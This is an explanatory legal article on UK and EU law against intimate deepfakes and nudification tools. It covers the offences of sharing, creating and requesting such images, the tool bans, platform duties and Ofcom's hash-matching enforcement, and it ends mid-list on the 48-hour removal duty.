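# UK and EU law on deepfake intimate images and synthetic media

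## The UK crimes of sharing, creating and requesting intimate deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI that falsely appears authentic. An intimate deepfake shows a real person naked, partly undressed or in a sexual act, although no camera recorded the scene. Making one takes little skill. In January 2026 an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) described how users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social media platform X, could upload a picture of someone and ask it to remove the clothes. Dedicated apps and websites do the same, and all such software is usually called nudification tools. Lawyers and regulators also use a wider term, non-consensual intimate image (NCII), for any intimate image, real or fake, made or shared without the consent of the person in it.

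The UK and the EU use four kinds of rule against these images: criminal offences for making or sharing them, bans on the tools, duties on the platforms that carry them, and a requirement to label synthetic media, sexual or not. These rules concern images of adults. Sexual images of children fall under separate and stricter law.

The deepfake offences in the Sexual Offences Act 2003 apply only in England and Wales, one of the UK's three criminal jurisdictions, while the platform duties in the Online Safety Act 2023 cover the whole UK. The EU's offence of sharing sexual deepfakes comes from a directive, which sets a minimum that each member state must write into its own law, in this case by June 2027. The EU's labelling rule is in the AI Act, which applies directly because it is a regulation.

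Scotland and Northern Ireland are writing their own offences but were behind England and Wales in the summer of 2026. Bailie (2026) reports in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly dated 28 August 2026, that the Scottish Government had recently consulted on offences of creating or requesting an intimate image, an approach similar to England's. Northern Ireland's Department of Justice had consulted on a broader package that also covers sharing sexually explicit deepfakes of adults and threatening to share them. The Justice Minister planned to add the new offences to the Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill at its Consideration Stage, when Assembly members vote on amendments.

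### Sharing and threatening to share

The older English law on "revenge porn" did not cover deepfakes. Section 33 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 made it a crime to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of a person who appears in it. The prosecution also had to prove an intention to cause that person distress, as the barristers' chambers 5KBW explain. Someone who shared a fake in a group chat for amusement, hoping its subject would never find out, had no such intention. Section 35 was a bigger obstacle. It excluded images that were private and sexual only because someone had altered or combined photographs, and images that connected the victim with the sexual content only because of such editing. Digitally undressed photographs and faces pasted on to pornography both fall within this exclusion.

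On 31 January 2024, section 188 of the Online Safety Act replaced the 2015 offence with a new section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act. Prosecutors can still charge the old offence for acts before that date, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Rape and Sexual Offences*. A person commits the base offence in section 66B by intentionally sharing a photograph or film that shows, or "appears to show", someone else in an intimate state, if that person does not consent and the sharer does not reasonably believe that they do. The words "appears to show" bring in fakes. The definition of a photograph does too, as the law firm Mills & Reeve's *What does the law have to say about Grok, digital undressing* (2026) points out, because it includes a realistic image made or altered by computer graphics.

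A person shares an image by giving or showing it to another person, or making it available to them, by any means. One recipient is enough, and showing someone the image on a phone counts. The provider of the internet service used to share the image is not treated as sharing it, so the offence cannot be used against a platform that merely carries the image.

Three more serious offences build on the base offence:

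- **Sharing to cause alarm, distress or humiliation.** The prosecution must prove the intention and the lack of consent. It does not have to disprove a reasonable belief in consent.
- **Sharing for sexual gratification**, whether the sharer's own or someone else's. Here a reasonable belief in consent still matters.
- **Threatening to share.** The person making the threat must intend the victim, or someone who knows the victim, to fear that the threat is real, or must be reckless about it. The prosecution need not prove that the image exists, an important point when an app could produce one after the threat.

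A person charged only with the base offence has a defence if they prove a reasonable excuse. This defence does not apply to charges of sharing to humiliate or for gratification, but a court that acquits on either of those charges may convict of the base offence instead.

Section 66C exempts some sharing, but its exemptions suit real photographs better than fakes. One covers an image taken in a public place, where the person was in the intimate state voluntarily and could not reasonably expect privacy, such as a photograph of a streaker at a football match. It is hard to see how this could help someone who shares a synthetic image, since such an image is not taken in any place. Another exemption covers images already in public circulation with the person's agreement. It applies only to the particular photograph or film, so if a woman posts a holiday photo, the exemption does not cover a faked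 naked version of it. The remaining exemptions concern medical care and ordinary family pictures of children.

### Creating

For two years after that reform, someone in England and Wales could make an intimate deepfake of an adult, show it to nobody and commit none of these offences. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 closed this gap by adding two sections to the Sexual Offences Act, 66E on creating and 66F on requesting. The Act received Royal Assent in the summer of 2025, but ministers brought these sections into force only on 6 February 2026, after the public outcry over Grok. *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, mentions complaints that the government had been too slow. Because of the delay, the new offences do not cover the creation of images at the height of the Grok episode in January, although sharing those images was already a crime.

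Under section 66E, a person commits an offence by intentionally creating a purported intimate image of someone else without that person's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. Motive is irrelevant, so creating the image out of curiosity is as much an offence as creating it for revenge. Consent can be general or specific. An honest belief in consent is not enough unless it is also reasonable, which depends on all the circumstances, including any steps the creator took to find out whether the person consented.

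The Act calls the fake a "purported intimate image". The image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, without being only a photograph or film of the person. This seems to leave out drawings and obvious cartoons. The image must also appear to show an adult, judged by the predominant impression it gives, even if some physical features are those of someone under 18. Finally, it must appear to show the person in an intimate state.

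Edits that expose nothing new are excluded, so someone who crops or brightens a real nude photograph has not created a purported intimate image. The exclusion does not apply if the edited version appears to show a person, or an intimate detail or act, that was not in the original. Digitally undressing someone in a clothed photograph or swapping a face into a pornographic film is therefore covered by the offence. Sharing the brightened nude without consent would still be an offence under section 66B.

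A person accused of creating an image has a defence if they prove they had a reasonable excuse. The Act gives no examples of what would qualify. It requires the Secretary of State to review how the defence is working and publish the result within two years of commencement, by early February 2028.

### Is a bikini an "intimate state"?

Many of the Grok images did not show nudity. The University of Oxford describes people being shown in underwear, bikinis or transparent clothing, or in sexualised poses, and the law treats these kinds of image differently.

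Section 66D lists what counts as an intimate state: a sexual act, or anything else that a reasonable person would consider sexual; exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, in whole or in part; and urination, defecation and the personal care associated with them. Body parts also count as "exposed" if they are visible through wet or transparent clothing, covered only by underwear, or hidden by something, such as a hand or a digital blur, that covers no more than underwear would. The last of these rules does not apply where clothing that the person is wearing hides the body part. The definition excludes anything, other than breastfeeding, "of a kind ordinarily seen in public".

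The offences cover an AI edit that leaves a woman in her underwear or a see-through dress, because it shows her in an intimate state. They probably do not cover an edit that puts her in an ordinary opaque bikini, because a bikini is not underwear and, as clothing, cannot count as a small obstruction. A skimpy bikini may leave part of the buttocks bare, which would meet the definition at first sight, but people commonly see such bikinis on beaches, so the exception applies. Clare McGlynn, a professor of law at Durham University, took the same view in the Guardian explainer *How the law protects victims of deepfakes* (Milmo and Gentleman, 2026), saying that the prompt "bikini" alone would not strictly be covered.

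A prosecutor would have two arguments against this. The first applies if the tool has also made the fabric transparent, or has put the woman in a pose that a reasonable person would call sexual and that is not ordinarily seen in public. The image then falls within the definition. The second is that people ordinarily see bikinis on a beach but not at a desk, so an edited office photograph shows something not ordinarily seen in public. This argument seems weaker to me than it first sounds, because the exception depends on the kind of thing the image shows and does not mention the setting.

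### Requesting

Section 66F makes it an offence to request, in general or specific terms, the creation of a purported intimate image of another person without that person's consent to the request and without reasonably believing that they consent. A separate offence covers asking that such an image, if one is made, include or leave out something in particular. Someone who only suggests a different pose in a thread about a planned deepfake commits this second offence.

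A request need not be in words. Agreeing to an offer counts, and so does meeting its conditions, for instance by paying. A request can be addressed to one person or to everyone who reads a forum. The offence is complete even if no image is ever made, and wherever in the world the recipient is. As with the creating offence, the accused has a defence if they prove a reasonable excuse.

A request under section 66F must go to a person or be available to people. An app is not a person, but the company behind it is one in law, so a prompt typed into a commercial service probably qualifies. Mills & Reeve assumed that section 66F would apply to people prompting Grok. Someone who runs an image model on their own laptop is not making a request to anyone, so the prosecution would have to rely on section 66E.

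### Penalties and time limits

The base offence of sharing and the offences of creating and requesting are summary offences, so only a magistrates' court can try them. The more serious sharing offences, and threats to share, can go to the Crown Court.

| Offence | In force since | Maximum penalty | Time limit for prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing, base offence: 66B(1) | 31 January 2024 | Six months in prison, a fine or both | Six months from the offence |
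| Sharing to cause distress or for sexual gratification, and threats: 66B(2) to (4) | 31 January 2024 | Two years in prison | None |
| Creating: 66E | 6 February 2026 | Six months in prison, a fine or both | Three years from the offence, and six months from sufficient evidence |
| Requesting: 66F | 6 February 2026 | Six months in prison, a fine or both | Three years from the offence, and six months from sufficient evidence |

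The six-month maximum sentence will rise to 51 weeks if ministers commence section 281(5) of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, but only for offences committed after that. Prosecutors must meet both time limits in the table for creating and requesting offences. The six-month time limit runs from the day a prosecutor learns of evidence that they think justifies a charge.

The base sharing offence has the shortest time limit for prosecution, which is odd because victims often discover an image long after it began to circulate. Schedule 13 to the Crime and Policing Act 2026 will give it the same limits as the creating and requesting offences, but that change still had no commencement date in the official text of July 2026.

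### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a man uploads a female colleague's staff photograph to a nudification app and asks for a nude version. He keeps the result on his phone and sends it to one friend a week later. The colleague knows nothing about this.

If the requesting offence in section 66F covers requests to software, which is uncertain, he commits it when he submits the photograph, even if the app refuses.

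When the nude image appears, the charge is creating it, under section 66E. Mills & Reeve ask whether the user or the AI creates the image, and no definition in the Act settles this. The natural answer is the user, because the offence requires intention, which he has, and because people say that a photographer took a picture, not that the camera did. If a court disagreed, section 66F would be the fallback. Separate offences cover the app's maker and supplier, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on those offences.

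He commits no further offence under these sections during the week he only keeps the image, because none of them punishes possession. In South Korea, according to Bailie, possessing, buying, saving or even watching a sexually explicit deepfake can bring up to three years in prison.

If a man sends his friend an intimate deepfake of a woman without her consent, he commits the base sharing offence in section 66B(1). If he did it to humiliate her, or for the friend's sexual gratification, the maximum sentence rises from six months to two years. The friend commits no offence under these sections by receiving the picture, but would by passing it on or having asked for it.

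If she finds out eight months later, the time limit on the base sharing offence will have passed. Prosecutors can still charge the man with creating and requesting the image, and with a more serious form of sharing if they can prove his purpose.

### Getting rid of the image

After a conviction, the court can take the image away from the offender by making a deprivation order under section 153 of the Sentencing Act 2020. The CPS notes that a court can make this order over non-consensual intimate material without an application from the prosecution. For the creating offence, the Data (Use and Access) Act treats the image, and anything that contains it, as property used in the crime, so an offender could lose the phone that holds it. The same applies to an image obtained through a criminal request, even if it is not quite what the offender asked for.

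Deprivation orders work better for phones and laptops than for copies in an online account. The government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026, updated on 19 May 2026, describes a new image deletion order, which courts will be able to make after a conviction for intimate image abuse. A court that could make the order but decides not to must give reasons. The factsheet gives no start date.

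### Enforcement

Prosecutions for sharing deepfakes can end in long sentences. Milmo and Gentleman cite the case of Brandon Tyler, from Braintree in Essex, who was jailed for five years in 2025 for posting deepfake pornography of women he knew to an online forum. No single offence in section 66B carries more than two years, so his sentence must reflect several counts or other crimes as well.

The record on creating and requesting is much thinner. No conviction under section 66E or 66F appears to have made the national news by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that there has been none, since many magistrates' court cases are heard with no reporter present. The Grok cases show how an investigation can fail before it reaches court. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice as X Fails To Hand Over* (2026), police had failed to identify or prosecute suspects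 in several of them by late September. Victims said that requests to X went unanswered and that suspects were anonymous or overseas. Section 66F may apply wherever the recipient of a request is, but it does not help police find the person who made the request.

The campaign group #NotYourPorn, the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day made the most detailed criticism of the police in a super-complaint submitted on 7 October 2026. Designated organisations can use this procedure to raise systemic failings in policing. #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint* gives a charging rate of 4.5% for image-based abuse across 39 police forces in 2025. The rate was below 1% in some forces, and several brought only one charge under section 66B that year. Home Office data showed 569 charges in 2025/26, while the Revenge Porn Helpline, a support service for victims, received almost 25,000 reports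 in 2025.

These are campaigners' figures, and they cover all image-based abuse, including real photographs and secret filming, so they can't be used to work out a charging rate for deepfakes. Dividing 569 by 25,000 would also be misleading, because the helpline counts calls for help, many of which never reach the police, and the two figures cover different periods. The 2025 charging rate predates sections 66E and 66F, so it is evidence only of how police handled the older offences.

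The complaint also draws on a survey of survivors, in which 44% had not gone to the police. Of those who had, 65% described problems with how evidence was gathered, 15% said the police took steps to get the images removed, and 48% would not report such abuse again. Because respondents chose to take part, those with bad experiences may be overrepresented, and the percentages may not hold for victims in general. The 23 detailed case studies are more useful for seeing what goes wrong. In almost 80% of them, the survivor reported failures such as officers not interviewing a suspect or not examining a device. Many survivors said the police had left them to collect the evidence themselves, and some had to ask friends or relatives to take screenshots of the images.

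## The EU directive's offence, and the bans on nudification tools

English law punishes someone who makes an intimate deepfake of an adult even if they show it to nobody, but no EU law requires member states to do the same. The EU's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (2024/1385) sets a lower minimum, and a state that copied it word for word would leave many deepfakes unpunished.

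### What the directive makes criminal

Article 5(1)(b) requires states to punish anyone who intentionally produces, manipulates or alters images, videos or similar material so that it appears to show a person engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then makes it accessible to the public online. This duty applies where the person does not consent and the conduct is likely to cause them serious harm.

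The directive therefore does not require states to punish someone who makes fakes of a colleague, even a hundred of them, but keeps them private. Azevedo, in *The Criminalization of Non-consensual Sexual Deepfakes*, a post for the research centre Lisbon Public Law, describes a duty to criminalise "the creation and dissemination" of sexual deepfakes, which is accurate only if the phrase means both acts together.

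The wording leaves it unclear whether Article 5(1)(b) covers people who repost. It joins producing the material to "subsequently making" it accessible, which suggests that one person must do both. Recital 19, in the directive's explanatory preamble, requires publication but does not specify who must publish. If one person must do both, a stranger who copies a fake from one forum to another falls outside Article 5(1)(b), unless a prosecutor can show that they aided the original offender.

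According to recital 18, "accessible to the public" means potentially reaching a number of persons, and courts should take account of the technology used. An open forum qualifies, and a large group chat probably does. The man in the earlier example who sent a fake nude of his colleague to a single friend probably would not commit the directive's offence, even though the friend could forward it.

He might also escape because nudification tools typically produce a nude with no sexual act, and Article 5(1)(b) mentions only sexually explicit activities. A prosecutor could turn to Article 5(1)(a), which covers published images of "the intimate parts of a person". But the body in a synthetic nude is not the victim's, and there would be little need for a separate rule on fakes if Article 5(1)(a) already covered them. States that want to punish fake nudes would do better to write that into their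 own law.

To meet the harm condition, the prosecution only has to show that serious harm was likely. A court can infer this from objective circumstances, so the offence can be complete before the victim knows the image exists. Plataforma Mulheres (2026), a Portuguese women's rights organisation, reports that survivors often suffer humiliation, anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress, particularly while the material stays online.

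### Are the conditions too narrow?

The central wrong in this offence is the lack of consent, which has little to do with harm or publicity. A defendant could argue that one more fake does little harm to an actress who is already the subject of thousands. Publicity is also a poor measure of harm, because a fake sent privately to a woman's employer or parents may hurt her more than the same picture on an obscure website.

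One argument for the conditions is that the EU has limited power to create criminal offences. Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the legal basis for the directive's offences, allows common criminal rules only for particularly serious crime with a cross-border dimension. A picture passed between two people in the same town is hard to fit within that limit. According to Recital 18, the directive sets minimum rules for only the most serious cyber violence, where technology amplifies the harm, and states are free to be stricter.

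This is a fair argument for the publicity condition but a weaker one for the harm condition. Publishing a realistic sexual fake of someone without their consent is nearly always likely to cause serious harm, so the harm condition excludes few cases but lets the defence contest harm in every prosecution.

Several states already go further. France added Article 226-8-1 to its Penal Code in May 2024. It punishes anyone who brings a sexual deepfake to the attention of the public "or a third party" without the consent of the person shown. Sharing it with one person is therefore enough, and the offence has no harm condition. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of €60,000, rising to three years and €75,000 for publication online.

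Article 612-quater of Italy's Criminal Code, in force since October 2025, makes it an offence to hand over, publish or otherwise spread a deceptive AI-made image, video or voice of a person without their consent, whether or not it is sexual. The sentence is one to five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove unjust harm and normally need a complaint from the victim. Neither the French nor the Italian article punishes a person who makes a deepfake without sharing it.

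Plataforma Mulheres lists France, Germany and Spain as countries with specific offences, and notes that other states rely on general privacy or defamation law.

### Threats, penalties and removal

Article 5(1)(c) of the directive covers threats to publish real or fake material only if the aim is to make a person do, accept or refrain from something. It applies to an ex-partner who demands money for not publishing the material, but not to one who makes the threat purely to frighten. The English offence of threatening to share would cover both.

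The maximum sentence for each of these offences must be at least one year in prison, though judges can impose less. States must also punish people who incite or assist these offences, but need not punish failed attempts. Courts must be able to treat at least one circumstance from a long list as aggravating. The list includes targeting a former partner, and targeting someone because she is a politician, journalist or human rights defender.

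Article 5(2) preserves freedom of expression and the freedom of the arts and sciences. It will be hardest to apply to satire, such as a sexual deepfake that mocks a head of government. The directive gives no test for such cases, so national courts will have to balance the victim's rights against the speaker's. Recital 20 excludes from the offence public authorities that handle the material in criminal investigations, and allows states to exempt helplines that pass it on to report a crime.

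Victims often care more about getting the image taken down. Article 23 requires states to ensure that publicly accessible material of the kinds described in Article 5(1)(a) and (b) is promptly removed, or that access to it is blocked. Their authorities must be able to issue binding orders, normally to the company that hosts the material. Where removal is not feasible, they can order another intermediary to block access if it has the technical ability. The directive does not define "promptly" as a fixed number of hours. If criminal proceedings end without a finding that anyone committed an offence, the authorities must lift the order. An image could then lawfully return because the prosecution failed for an unrelated reason.

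Member states have until 14 June 2027 to put the directive into national law (European Commission, 2024). Until they do, prosecutors must rely on existing national offences, because a directive cannot by itself make anyone guilty of a crime. Ireland chose to take part in the directive, but Denmark is not bound by it.

### Two bans on the tools

Prosecuting users one at a time does little about a website that makes fake nude images of thousands of women a day, so both the UK and the EU banned nudification tools in 2026. Supplying such a tool is a crime in England and Wales, while the EU treats the tool mainly as an unlawful product.

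| | England and Wales: section 66I, Sexual Offences Act 2003 | EU: Article 5(1)(ba), AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 29 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply | Placing on the market, putting into service, using |
| Test | What a reasonable person would consider the tool to be for | Intended purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards |
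| Images covered | Realistic images of an adult in an intimate state, including in underwear | Realistic images of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity |
| Sound alone | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | Three years in prison, a fine or both | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

### The English offence

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* created the offence, which concerns any "thing" for creating purported intimate images of a person or facilitating their creation. A thing can be a program, a file or a service, so the offence covers a website that gives its users no software.

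The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the tool to be used for making fake nudes. The prosecution does not have to prove that the developer wanted people to use it that way. A site that advertises with before-and-after pictures of undressed women would meet this test whatever its terms of service prohibit, but an ordinary photo editor would not.

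A general chatbot falls somewhere in between. If its owner learns that thousands of people are using it to make fake nude images of women and leaves it running unchanged, a court could count that knowledge among the circumstances. But a tool can be useful for a purpose without being supplied for it, and section 66I has no express rule for a general tool with poor safeguards.

The definition of the offence does not mention consent, so a tool for making synthetic nudes of willing performers is, at first sight, as illegal as one for making them of people who have not consented. Its supplier needs a defence, and must prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use for images of people who do not consent. A tick-box saying "I have permission" would hardly satisfy a court if the supplier could have checked the identity and agreement of the person in the picture.

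Further defences protect people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, the security services, and staff of Ofcom, the communications regulator, when they carry out its online safety work. No defence covers research or journalism as such. An academic who builds a nudification tool to test detection software would have to argue that the work helps to prevent crime, or that keeping others from accessing the tool amounts to taking all reasonable steps.

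Internet companies that only carry or temporarily store data do not commit the offence. Nor does a company that hosts a tool uploaded by a user, if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. This protection matters to app stores and to the websites where developers share AI models. It also gives victims' groups a reason to send notices, because a host that has received one can no longer claim it did not know.

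If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too. Someone sentenced to at least 12 months becomes subject to the notification rules for sex offenders. UK nationals and companies can commit the offence abroad. Foreign operators are harder to prosecute, since prosecutors would first have to show that the supply or offer took place in England and Wales, and then bring the operator to court.

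The Home Office published its guidance on these sections on 15 October 2026, three and a half months after the offence took effect. It is addressed to chief officers of police, including those of the specialist transport, defence and nuclear forces. The guidance is non-statutory, so it can't change what the prosecution must prove.

### Why possession is not an offence

The House of Lords wanted to go beyond the ban on making and supplying nudification tools and, through amendment 505, make it a crime to possess one. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a transcript of the Commons debate of 14 April, shows ministers promoting the ban while considering the amendment. They later asked the Lords to drop it.

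Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, argued in a Lords debate that many users do not possess these tools in the legal sense, because they access them through a website. She also expected the supply offence, together with the duties of social media companies, search engines and chatbots, to effectively ban the tools without a possession offence.

Her argument about websites is sound, but it does not cover software people download and run on their own computers. If police find such a program on a suspect's laptop but no images, they can charge him only if he made or adapted the program, or supplied it to others. Once he has used it on a real woman without her consent, the creating offence in section 66E applies. A possession offence would have helped mainly where the suspect had deleted the pictures or had not yet made any.

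### The EU prohibition

The AI Act's original list of banned practices did not include nudification. The European Commission did not propose adding it in November 2025, when it put forward the "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council of member state governments and the European Parliament both added equivalent bans to their negotiating positions in March 2026. The ban in the final text is more detailed than either.

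*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added the ban on nudification tools to Article 5 of the AI Act. The ban applies to AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A separate provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

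Providers, meaning those who develop an AI system or put it on the market, break the rule that applies to them if making such material is the system's intended purpose. They also break it if the system's design, training or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. English law has no express rule of this second kind for general image models.

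Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, including removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, and detecting abuse. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them. One user extracting one nude after days of trying does not prove a breach, but a prompt that works repeatedly, and that the company knows about, would be strong evidence of one.

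Deployers are those who use AI systems for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. They break the rule only if they use a system in order to make the banned material. An advertising agency does not break it if its image generator accidentally produces a nude. A private individual who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a neighbour's photograph does not break it either, because he is not a deployer.

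The EU ban covers a narrower range of images than English law. Recital 12 excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. The ban therefore does not cover a tool that puts women in opaque underwear, although the tool's output falls within the English definition of an intimate state. The ban also excludes images of cartoonish or physically impossible bodies and images in which nobody is identifiable. Edits do not count as manipulation if they neither expose more of the body nor change the nature of a sexual act, so software that brightens an existing nude is lawful under both the EU and English rules.

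The technology news site AlgeriaTech reports that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of global turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, but under Article 99(6) of the AI Act the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies. The lower cap greatly weakens the threat to the typical operator, since a nudification business with a turnover of €1 million faces a fine of at most €70,000. Member states can add other penalties, including criminal ones.

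The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone enforces the prohibition against systems built into very large online platforms and, generally, against systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Grok on X meets both criteria. The Office can impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company defies its decisions. National authorities deal with most other providers, including small websites that only offer nudification. The prohibition had applied for three days by 5 December 2026, too short a time for any of these powers to have been tested.

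### Open-weight models

The bans differ most over open-weight image models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and change them. Suppose a company releases such a model with a filter against nudity. A hobbyist trains it further on pornography and posts the result online for free, and a third person downloads it.

In England the company is probably safe, because a reasonable person would not consider that it supplied the model for making fake nudes. The hobbyist is the obvious defendant because he adapted the model and supplied the result, and he can be guilty even if he earned no money. If he posted only a small add-on file that does nothing without the original model, he would still have supplied something that facilitates the creation of the images. He could be guilty even without posting anything, since adapting the model for this use is itself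 an offence.

The company faces more legal risk under EU law. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to banned practices. The test is whether the model can produce the images without "significant technical modification". The company is at risk if a user can remove the filter by deleting a line of code, but probably not if someone must first retrain the model on thousands of new pictures. A ready-made add-on that takes a minute to install falls between these cases, and the regulation does not settle whether it is a significant modification. The company could also argue that the ban covers only AI systems, and that bare parameters are a model and not yet a system.

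Once the parameters are public, the company cannot recall them. Recital 12 therefore requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, with open-source releases as its example. This makes care before release more important for these models than for a chatbot that its owner can still change.

The hobbyist may face less liability in the EU than in England. He intended the model to make the banned images, but the AI Act defines placing on the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity, and an amateur's free upload may not count as commercial. The operator of a website that charges for access to his version could not make that argument.

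A person who downloads the adapted model and runs it at home breaks neither ban on tools. In England, he commits the creating offence as soon as he makes a fake nude of a woman without her consent. In an EU state that has done only what the directive requires, he commits no offence until he publishes a fake. Even publishing it may not be an offence if it shows her naked but not in a sexual act.

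## What platforms must do, and how Ofcom enforces it

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to remove illegal deepfakes, which can stay online even after the person who made them is punished or the app they used is banned. Ofcom checks that platforms comply.

### How a crime becomes a platform duty

The Act covers user-to-user services, where people can see what other users post, and search services. It lists some crimes as priority offences, and a platform must act against content that amounts to one of them even if nobody has reported it. Sharing an intimate image without consent, whether real or fake, is a priority offence.

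Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the duties of a user-to-user service. The provider must first assess the risk that illegal content poses on its service. It must then take proportionate measures to stop people encountering priority illegal content and to reduce the risk that people use the service to commit priority offences. It must also minimise how long such content stays up, and remove it swiftly once it knows about it. These duties have applied since March 2025.

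Because the measures have to be proportionate, a platform is in breach when its systems are inadequate, and a single fake that gets past a good system is weak evidence of a breach. This makes the duty workable for a site with millions of uploads a day, but a breach is slow to prove because Ofcom has to examine the whole system.

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The cap is therefore £18 million for any company with revenue below £180 million, however small, whereas under the AI Act a small turnover would lower the cap. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it in the UK. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it was unlikely to seek blocking routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression.

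Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a law firm's note from June, says that the newer offences of creating and requesting a deepfake will become priority offences, but there is no clear sign that they have yet. The delay makes little difference to most platforms, because anyone who posts a fake is sharing it, and sharing is already a priority offence. It matters more for a forum where men post a woman's clothed photographs and ask others to digitally undress her, since the thread may contain no intimate image. Once requesting is a priority offence, the forum will have to act against such posts without waiting for a complaint.

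### Hash matching

Ofcom's main tool against repeated sharing is hash matching, which compares the hash, or digital fingerprint, of an upload with a database of hashes of known images. The leading database for images of adults is StopNCII, which belongs to the online safety charity SWGfL.

Suppose a woman finds a fake nude of herself on a website. She saves a copy and selects it on StopNCII.org. Software on her device calculates the picture's hash and sends only the hash to the database, so the picture never leaves her device. When somebody later tries to post the picture on a platform that uses the database, the platform hashes the upload, finds the match and can block the picture before anyone sees it. In September, Ofcom (2026) quoted SWGfL's chief executive, David Wright, confirming that the tool accepts AI-generated deepfakes.

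Ofcom added hash matching to its codes of practice with effect from 30 September 2026, as measure ICU C14 for user-to-user services and ICS C8 for search services. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's running log of the regime, notes that the search measure is for large general search services. The user-to-user measure, set out in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), applies to services that let users post pictures or videos and fall into one of these groups:

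- services at high risk of intimate image abuse whose main purpose is pornography, or which store and share files, whatever their size;
- other high-risk services with more than 700,000 monthly active users in the UK;
- large services at medium or high risk.

The measure does not cover a general discussion forum with 50,000 British users and one board for swapping deepfakes, although the Act's basic duties still apply to the forum. Nor does it cover a picture that one person sends privately to another, even on a service it covers, because platforms need to check only content that users communicate publicly.

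The code recommends perceptual hashing, which gives similar pictures similar hashes and so catches cropped or compressed copies. Cryptographic hashing finds only exact copies, and the code allows it only for video, where the database does not support perceptual hashing. Looser perceptual matching finds more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Providers have to balance missed copies against false matches, record how they did so and review the balance at least every six months.

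Human reviewers are the main protection against mistakes. Under the code, a hash made on a victim's phone will normally be "unverified", because nobody else has looked at the picture. The first time an upload matches such a hash, the platform should treat the match only as a reason for suspicion and review the picture. It may remove later matches automatically if it is confident enough in its system. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends more review where the matching is loose or the hashes are unverified, and less where the system is reliable and a delay would leave a victim's picture online. It does not set a percentage. Reviewers should also sample pictures that the system did not flag, to find what it misses.

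The codes are recommendations, so a platform can leave out hash matching if it shows that it curbs the spread of these images equally well by other means. An adult site might, for instance, check the identity and consent of everyone shown before publishing anything. The standard is fairly demanding, because Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) says the hash-matching measure is aimed at databases at least as good as StopNCII's.

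A consent check of that kind would also deal with the main weakness of hash matching, which is that a newly generated image matches nothing until someone has hashed it. The woman in the example can block further copies of the fake she found, but the man who made it can produce another from the same photograph in a minute. The new image will have a different body or pose, and probably a different hash. Hash matching was designed for real photographs, which are limited in number, and it works on deepfakes mainly when people keep sharing the same ones.

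Ofcom began enforcement before the measures took effect, opening a programme on 9 September that focuses on adult sites and instant messaging. By 26 October, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services. It has not named them because of the nature of the sites. Reed Smith describe one as an image-hosting service and the other as a content-sharing service. Several of the services contacted were adopting StopNCII's system.

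Several other services had blocked users in the UK. Doing so probably takes a site outside the Act's practical reach, since the duties protect people in the UK. It helps the woman in the picture much less, because her image stays online for everyone abroad and for anyone in the UK who hides their location with a virtual private network.

### The 48-hour duty

If a fake is not in any database, the victim has to rely on reporting it. Section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires platforms to have systems designed to take down a reported intimate image as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours at most. Search services must remove it from their results within the same time. The duty came into force on 29 June 2026. It applies across the UK, as the Home Office minister Hanson (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*.

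A valid report must:

- declare that the content is an intimate image within the Act's definition;
- declare that the person reporting is the one shown, or is acting for them;
- declare that the report is in good faith and true to the best of their knowledge;
- give enough information for the provider to find the content;
- give contact details.

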